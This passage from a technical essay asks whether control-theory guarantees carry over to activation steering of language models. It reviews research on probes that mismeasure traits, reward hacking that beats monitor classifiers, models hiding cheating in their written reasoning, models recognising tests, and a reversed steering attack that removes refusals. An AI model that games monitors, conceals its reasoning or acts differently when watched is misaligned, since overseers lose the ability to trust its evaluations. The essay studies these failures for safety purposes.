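An integral term would not remove this offset, because it would add up the reported error. Offset-free control relies on differences between predicted and actual readings, and here the two match exactly. The supervisor needs an independent measurement of the true quantity, once at the start to find $m_0$ and again after a small edit to find $g_T$. For truthfulness, it could use questions with known answers, but the mismatches may be different for the questions that users ask. If the supervisor could at least bound the mismatches, it could leave a margin, as tube MPC does. In the example, bounds of 0.2 on $m_0$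 and 0.1 on $\rho$ would require aiming about 0.3 short of a limit.

Erramilli proves that the observer is exact on every activation the edits can reach if it is right at the start and its weights match the true ones along the directions of the edits. For example, if the activation has three entries and the controller can change only the first two, a wrong weight on the third can add to the starting mismatch but does not affect the response.

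### Edits that change only the reading

An edit may also leave the true quantity unchanged. Then $g_T = 0$ and $\rho = -1$, and the formula reduces to $e_T = e_0$. In the example, the true error would stay at 0.8 while the reported error fell to 0.005.

This can happen with a probe that fits its training data perfectly. In the earlier LiSeCo example, the probe had weights (1, 2), and the controller moved the activation from (3, 1) to (2.6, 0.2) to lower the reading from 5 to 3. Suppose the trait's true weights are (2, −1), which also give 5 at (3, 1). The two sets of weights agree whenever the first entry is three times the second, so if all the training activations have that ratio, the data fit both equally well. The correction moves the activation away from that ratio, to a point where the probe reads 3 but the trait is still 2 × 2.6 − 0.2 = 5.

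Experiments on language models have produced similar failures. In *Stories in Space* (2026), an edit along a probe's weights at one layer changed the probe's reading there but not the model's behaviour. The change faded within a few layers, perhaps because other components compensated. Edits at a range of layers did change the output. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a steering direction to make correct answers more frequent. All seven changed the outputs, but none as intended, although the evaluations were small. *Representation Without Control* (2026) also warns that a variable can be readable from the activations without influencing what the model does.

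Steering against toxicity changed the text that models wrote, so a probe's direction can also work for control. The probe's accuracy does not show whether its direction will work, so the supervisor has to test each direction by editing along it and measuring the behaviour.

### Tests on small transformers

The error formula is exact only if the true quantity and the estimate are both linear in the activation, apart from a constant. To see how well it works in a nonlinear network, Erramilli trained small transformers with two blocks of layers on sequences that contain two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The target was

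$$y = 0.35x_1 + 0.25x_2 + \gamma\,x_1x_2 + \text{noise}.$$

For one type of target, $\gamma$ was 1.15, so most of the effect appeared only when both features were present. For the other, $\gamma$ was zero. Each type had 12 independently trained networks. The controller edited the activation after the first block, and the second block then ran as usual. Each run had 15 steps and used the same gain as above, 0.35.

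In the first test, Erramilli fixed the expected response at 0.85 and varied the two mismatches and the distance to the target. The formula's prediction correlated at 0.952 with the actual final error and had the right sign in 96% of conditions. These results held despite noticeable curvature, with the output deviating from a linear prediction by 16% of its movement at the largest distances. After a simple rescaling fitted on the other 11 networks, the prediction's average error was 0.063. Predictions that used only the starting mismatch were off by 0.302, and those that used only the convergence factor $p$ were off by 0.367.

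The second test compared an observer that reads the two features separately with a pairwise observer that also reads their product. When the target contained the product, the pairwise observer reduced the total squared tracking error over the run by 29% and did better in 11 of the 12 networks. It had no reliable advantage otherwise. A more detailed observer therefore helps if the added detail represents something the target depends on.

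Each observer also had its own edit direction, so the 29% applies to the observer and direction together. When Erramilli combined one observer with the other's direction for the target with the product, the loop was unstable in 10 of 12 networks. In those networks, moving along the direction did not raise the observer's estimate, so the reported error could not shrink.

### An observer for a hidden belief

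A second set of experiments used a quantity that changes from token to token. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, trained a small transformer on text generated by two independent hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process with an unseen state that influences each visible symbol. The experimenter can calculate the exact probability of each unseen state from the symbols so far. An ideal predictor would assign these same probabilities, so the experimenter can check the observer's estimate against a correct value, which isn't available for a natural-language task.

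The controller steered the network's belief about the first process. Erramilli built ten observers with different kinds and amounts of error, including one that used only the latest symbol, and kept the network, the controller and the edit direction the same. Larger observer errors led to larger control errors, with a rank correlation of 0.95. However, a linear probe sometimes gave slightly better control than the exact calculation, possibly because its estimate was closer to the belief that the network actually represents and the controller edits.

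Control could also succeed on the target while causing a side effect. In another test, the observer and the edit direction both mixed the first belief with half of the second, which the controller was supposed to leave alone. The mean squared error on the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 achieved with an exact, unmixed observer. But the second belief moved more, with its movement rising from 0.037 to 0.079. A supervisor that measured only the target would have missed this. The test changed the observer and the edit direction together, so it does not show which of them caused the side effect.

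These results support the formula's account of where control errors come from, but the evidence is thin. Both of Erramilli's papers are single-author preprints, like Jayabahu's. The loops ran only on small transformers, with target quantities known by construction. Nobody can calculate the correct value of a large language model's intent in this way, so we don't know how large the two mismatches would be in such a model. Erramilli also does not claim that the formula works for controlling text token by token.

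### When a classifier replaces the constraint

A minimum altitude directly limits the quantity that matters to the pilot, whereas a limit on a classifier's score applies only to a substitute for the property people want. A controller can therefore satisfy the score limit perfectly without producing that property.

Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller guarantees only the observer's reading. Their robot experiments allow a direct comparison, and the table shows how often the robot behaved as intended.

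| Intended behaviour | Runs per method | Without steering (%) | With steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at the base (simulation) | 100 | 28 | 73 |
| Grasp a coffee mug by the handle | 50 | 14 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 50 | 52 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 50 | 48 | 100 |

Steering helped in every task, but about a quarter of the grasps were still wrong, possibly because the type of grasp depends on the whole movement and early activations may not yet determine it. The two perfect results come from 50 runs each, so they rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

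Clipping the commanded movement also worked well for limiting how high the robot lifts an object, and it needs no probe. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety and suggest that such filters could complement it.

The gap between a score and the property it is meant to measure can widen when an optimiser has more freedom. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards long answers without properly checking whether they are correct. Training against it can make a network wordier, choosing the best of several answers can favour the longest, and an automatic search for better prompts may add an instruction to elaborate. These methods can exploit the scorer's flaw without representing it, because they only need to produce some outputs that benefit from the flaw and then favour those outputs. A planner that searches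 many candidates exploits its model's optimistic errors in the same way.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming tasks, using a classifier to penalize cheating. Most runs still ended in cheating. Simulated classifiers with random errors did as well as the real one or better, though their accuracies were only 70% and 90%. Training can exploit patterns in a real classifier's errors, which random errors lack, so a real classifier's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. If the classifier misses 5% of the cheating answers at first, and training removes only the kinds that it catches, it will eventually miss all the cheating that remains.

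Classifiers that read a model's written reasoning have the same weakness. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that a model penalised for what such a classifier detects may keep cheating but write reasoning that obscures it.

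## Do the other conditions for stability and safety hold for trained networks?

The proofs for receding-horizon control require a measured state and suitable constraints. They also require an accurate model or a bound on the model's error, a plant that does not change, a terminal set, a feasible first plan and enough computing time.

### Curvature constants from sampled runs

Skifstad and colleagues set each curvature constant $L_i$ in Activation-LQR's worst-case bound to the largest value of $2\|r\|/\|\delta z\|^2$ in their sampled runs, where $r$ is the linearisation error and $\delta z$ the deviation from the nominal path. A new run may exceed this value. If it is exchangeable with the $N$ sampled runs, it can exceed the maximum at a given layer with probability up to $1/(N+1)$. For the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and 200 sampled runs, the chance of exceeding at least one constant could be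 as high as 13%. Their check of the finished bound on ten runs can rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

New prompts may also be unlike the sampled ones. Skifstad and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and Japanese prompts whose activations had to follow a path taken from programming prompts. The linearisation error grew and the bound loosened, but the activations still tracked their path. Constants estimated only from ordinary prompts could therefore be too small for unusual ones, even where the controller works.

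An engineer could instead calculate an upper limit on the curvature from the weights, because a smooth layer has bounded curvature on any bounded region. The calculation would have to assume the worst case in every part of the layer at once, which tends to give a very large constant. In the earlier example with $L = 1$, raising $L$ above 1.25 would make the bound grow at every layer from any starting deviation. Skifstad and colleagues point to a statistical method that estimates a probable upper limit from samples, but this limit would still hold only for prompts like the sampled ones.

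Test edits can also measure how the network responds to an input, but the size of the edit matters. Erramilli bounds the error of a measured response by

$$\frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon D^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the edit, $L$ bounds the curvature of the output and $D$ is how far an edit of size 1 moves the activation. The remaining terms come from measurement and sampling errors. With $L = 2$, $D = 1$, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\nu = 0$, the bound is smallest at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where it is 0.2. An edit ten times larger or smaller gives a bound of about 1. The supervisor should therefore test edits of the size it intends to use, on prompts that it did not use to fit the model.

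### Smooth layers and discontinuous text

An error bound for one forward pass does not carry over to a whole reply, because the program picks a token after each pass. For example, it may draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick the first of two candidate tokens if the number is below that token's probability. If the draw is 0.500, a probability of 0.501 gives the first token and 0.499 gives the second. A tiny change in the activations can therefore change the next token and everything after it. For a fixed sequence of random draws, the text is a discontinuous function of the activations, so error bounds based on smoothness fail when each time step is one token.

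The token probabilities do change smoothly, which allows a weaker guarantee. Suppose that steering errors shift at most 0.1% of the probability from some tokens to others, whatever the text so far. One can then pair the random draws of the predicted and actual runs so that both pick the same token with probability at least 99.9% at each step. The two texts are identical with probability at least 90% after 100 tokens, but this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000. The guarantee does not limit how different the texts can become once they differ.

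The safety score may also be less smooth than the proof requires. Singh and colleagues need a twice continuously differentiable classifier, and many practical classifiers are not. They suggest running the filter on a smooth substitute. If the substitute's score is always within 0.03 of the original's and the filter keeps the substitute's margin above 0.1, the original classifier's margin stays above 0.07. This again requires a bound on the substitute's largest error.

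### Inputs that push the wrong way

In an earlier example, a controller tolerated an input more than three times as strong as its model assumed, but not one that acted in the wrong direction.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering often acts in the wrong direction. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour. For each set, they computed a steering vector from 250 questions, added it to one layer's activations on 500 others, and measured how it changed the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. The average effect was in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions the preference moved the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

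Adding the vector always raises the reading along the vector's direction at that layer, so feedback from this reading would not reveal the mistake. If the true quantity in the earlier observer example responds in the wrong direction, with a tenth of the expected strength, the reported error still falls to 0.005 while the true error rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 questions were almost identical, so sampling noise does not explain the failures, and more data of the same kind would not help much. Steering worked better where individual questions gave similar activation differences and where the activations for the two answers were clearly separated along the vector. For example, if the differences for three kinds of question are 3, 2 and −1 along some direction, their average is positive, so adding it moves the activations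 for the third kind the wrong way.

Rewording the training prompts didn't solve the problem either. Seven prompt formats gave vectors that sometimes pointed in very different directions, but none was clearly better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that a single direction is too simple a description of many behaviours. A controller whose direction depends on the prompt might do better. Braun and colleagues tested only a fixed vector on one older model, and are unsure whether the result extends to methods that transform the activation in more complicated ways.

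*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the failures of individual prompts into types. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the group of tests, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. In another 10 to 27%, the network was highly sensitive to small perturbations and steering had almost no effect. A supervisor could measure the activation's direction and the network's sensitivity before steering, and leave such prompts to another safeguard. But 10 to 35% of failures looked just like successes on every measured property.

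### Long contexts and new weights

In the layer model, the plant changes with every token. Attention draws on the earlier text, so each new token alters how the layers respond to a change in the final activation, but Activation-LQR uses the same gains throughout. Skifstad and colleagues found that the layers' linear approximations were more alike within one kind of text, such as code, than between code and Japanese or between code and jailbreak prompts. Approximations from different kinds of text were still more alike than expected by chance.

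Their replies had at most 100 tokens in the toxicity tests and 50 in the truthfulness tests, so these tests don't show whether the gains still suit the network after a conversation of many thousands of tokens. Recording the data needed to check this is feasible. In Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, one set of activations from all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2 gigabytes for 1,500 tokens. That paper's steering tests, however, used questions with single-letter answers.

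A model update changes the weights and can invalidate the feature directions, the linear approximations and the gains all at once. If the supplier announces the update, the supervisor can recompute them, which makes an update easier to handle than unnoticed wear in a machine. Skifstad and colleagues needed about 30% more memory than the model itself occupied to compute the approximations for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and about 70% more for Llama-3.1-70B. The engineer also has to repeat the behavioural tests, because the updated model may respond differently to the same input.

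### Self-repair

A network can also compensate for an intervention without any change to its weights. In GPT-2-small, an early language model, some attention heads (the units within a layer that move information between tokens) help complete a sentence with the right name. If an experimenter disables them, backup heads partly take over this function. Erramilli's measurements reproduce this effect.

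Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce a word. Disabling head A alone has no effect, and neither does disabling head B alone, but disabling both removes the word. A model that adds up separate effects predicts zero for the joint intervention. Rescaling the effects cannot correct this, because any multiple of zero is zero. The model needs a term for the pair,

$$y = x_A a + x_B b + x_{AB}\,ab,$$

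where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the experimenter disables the head and 0 otherwise. Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are zero and $x_{AB}$ is −1.

Self-repair doesn't violate the assumption of an unchanging plant, because the backup was always part of the network's equations, even though the simplified model omitted it. Linear approximations of the later layers include the compensation that appears for small edits, but they can miss a backup that only a large edit activates.

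Erramilli proposes adding as few correction terms as possible to the simple model and checking it on interventions not used for fitting. In one test, multiplying all predicted effects by a single fitted factor raised the share of variance explained from 82% to 96%. On GPT-2-small, the simple model needed a term for the interaction between two groups of heads. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a model without pair terms explained 98% of the variance in how refusals responded to a set of interventions, and adding pair terms gave no detectable improvement. Self-repair is therefore not always a serious obstacle. But 1,000 components form 499,500 possible pairs, so an engineer cannot routinely test them all and may miss an important one.

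### Recovery from steering

Compensation can also happen over many tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered 38 "explain how" questions. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability but began writing about body positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better explanation, although the steering was still active.

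Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1% of trials. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the share of trials in which Llama-3.3-70B improved its answer from 3.8% to 14.8%.

Much of this self-correction is a reaction to the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and its answer nearly always improved when it did. Reacting to the text does not fully explain why the steered model stayed on topic after restarting, while the steering continued. McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Switching these off reduced restarts by a quarter, while switching off random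 features did not reduce them.

For a supervisor, the network thus contains a second feedback loop, which operates from token to token. A controller designed for single forward passes does not account for this loop, which may counteract safety interventions as well as harmful manipulation of the activations. However, the measured effect is small, and the experiments used steering that made the answers visibly irrelevant. Steering that produces a polite continuation of a hostile prompt might not trigger a restart at all. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so less explicit forms of recovery could be more common. They also could not tell whether the difference between models came from size, design or training.

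### Tests that the model recognises

An engineer fits a model of a plant to recorded runs and assumes the plant will respond the same way during operation, but a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

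Suppose a model would cause harm in 5% of certain situations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, independently of everything else, the engineer observes harm in 4.0% of them. The engineer could correct this modest error if the recognition rate were known. But recognition may depend on the danger. If the model recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise cause harm, the engineer observes no harm, even though the model recognises only 5% of all tests.

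In terms of identification, whether the network recognises a test is a hidden state variable that has one value in the data and another in operation. Its effect can't be estimated from data in which it never varies. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because test runs and real runs are not exchangeable when this variable differs between them. Adding more tests that the network recognises only makes the estimate of its behaviour in recognised tests more precise.

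To remedy this, the engineer can vary the hidden variable by building tests from real conversations, monitoring a sample of actual use, or comparing responses to the same task with and without signs of a test. Each method reveals some of the difference in behaviour, but the engineer cannot safely stage every dangerous situation for real. Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested is not enough, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The engineer could also try to suppress this recognition by steering, but would then need a reliable probe for it.

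### The missing terminal set

For a language model, a terminal set would contain activations or conversations from which a known intervention keeps all future behaviour acceptable. Activation-LQR does not define such a set, and its plan ends with the current token.

Singh and colleagues come closer, with a proof that covers a certified region of a simplified transformer's states, where the input must be able to influence the safety margin. The region can never include every state, because the classifier's score has a highest and a lowest point, and the input loses its influence near both. The text is least toxic at the lowest point, so the filter can lose its influence in the safest states too.

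The proof shows that the margin stays positive as long as the state remains in the certified region, but it doesn't show that the state remains there. The region is therefore not known to be invariant, which a terminal set normally has to be.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a prompt whose margin starts too small or is already shrinking too fast. An operator can check for this before generation starts, but Singh and colleagues offer no method for prompts that fail the check, and they started all their simulated runs from admissible states.

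Experiments on real language models show that the starting prompt matters a lot. Without steering, about 5% of Llama-3-8B's continuations of randomly chosen prompts were toxic, compared with about 40% in a separate test with highly toxic prompts. The states in which a trained model refuses harmful requests are not a terminal set either. With its target reversed, an extended version of Activation-LQR that edits every token produced harmful answers to 77 to 97% of 104 harmful requests, depending on the model, while the same models complied with at most 5% without steering. This attack requires access to the activations, but it shows that the refusing states are not invariant under every input.

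For text, one simple candidate for the terminal set is the set of acceptable texts that have ended, since they stay acceptable once writing stops. A supervisor that checks each token before showing it could therefore always stop at the last acceptable version. This gives recursive feasibility with each token as one time step, provided that the classifier judges unfinished text correctly and the prompt is acceptable.

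Stopping the output protects less over longer timescales, because a user can spread a dangerous request over several messages, and an agent may have started a process that continues after it stops writing. The terminal set then has to include the rest of the conversation or the world outside it.

### Input strength and computing time

The proof by Singh and colleagues allows inputs of any size. Their correction can be as large as the shortfall in the safety condition divided by the input's influence, so a shortfall of 0.5 and an influence of 0.01 can require an input of 50.

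A computer can add a vector of almost any size to an activation, but the text soon degrades as the vector grows. Skifstad and colleagues tested their PID controller on Qwen-2.5-3B with highly toxic prompts. As they raised the strength setting from 1 to 1.5 and then 2, toxic continuations fell from 4.7% to 1.2% and then to zero. The share of unique word pairs also fell, from 58% to 33% and then to 9%, compared with 63% without steering. At a strength of 2, the text was almost pure repetition, which the toxicity rate alone doesn't reveal. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the same strength still left 60% of word pairs unique.

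The usable limit therefore depends on the model and probably on the prompt, and engineers find it by trial. Desai and colleagues clip their steering vectors and scale them separately for each layer to preserve fluency. With a clipped input, the controller may be unable to bring the text back from some prompts, just as the controller in the one-number plant cannot correct deviations above 5. None of these steering experiments measured how large a deviation the controller can correct.

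Computing time is a smaller problem for text. Activation-LQR slows the model only moderately, but planning over future tokens would take far longer. To compare ten candidate inputs over the next 20 tokens, a supervisor has to run the network 200 times for each token of the reply. At 47 tokens per second, the speed of unsteered Llama-3-8B in the earlier test, a 100-token reply would take about seven minutes. Running the ten candidates in parallel might reduce this to under a minute, but each candidate would need several runs if tokens are chosen at random.

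A language model can be paused while its controller computes, unlike an aircraft, which keeps moving. A late plan therefore delays the model's reply without making it less safe. This advantage disappears when the model controls a robot or trades in a market, because the surroundings change during the pause.

### What better identification could repair

An engineer can improve the curvature constants with more measurements, add terms that describe known forms of self-repair, recompute the gains after an update, and let the steering direction depend on the prompt. These are ordinary identification problems, though solving them may take a lot of work. The engineer can test each fix by checking whether the revised model predicts the effects of new interventions.

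Other gaps remain however well the model fits the available runs. Sampled text is discrete even when the model of the layers is smooth, so a guarantee for a whole reply has to be about probabilities. Data from recognised tests do not determine the behaviour in real use. More accurate predictions do not create a safe fallback where none exists. Without a terminal set or another argument for long-term safety, the proof does not cover what happens after the planned steps.

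Feedback may still be worth using without a guarantee, as it was in the insulin trials. For language models, Skifstad and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between a PID controller that reads the current activation and PID steering with vectors computed in advance. On Qwen-2.5-14B, 0.60% of continuations were toxic with feedback and 3.52% without it, and perplexity was slightly lower with feedback. On Llama-3-8B, the toxicity rates were nearly equal, at 0.66% with feedback and 0.70% without it. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the controller with feedback raised perplexity from 9 to 376, while the one without it raised perplexity only to 13. The controllers have different setpoints, so feedback may not fully account for these differences.

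Without a proof, a supervisor has to rely on tests to find out when feedback helps and when it does harm. Tests can support a claim about average toxicity on familiar kinds of prompts, but they are much weaker evidence about rare, deliberate harm by a model that can recognise a test, which is where a guarantee would be most useful.
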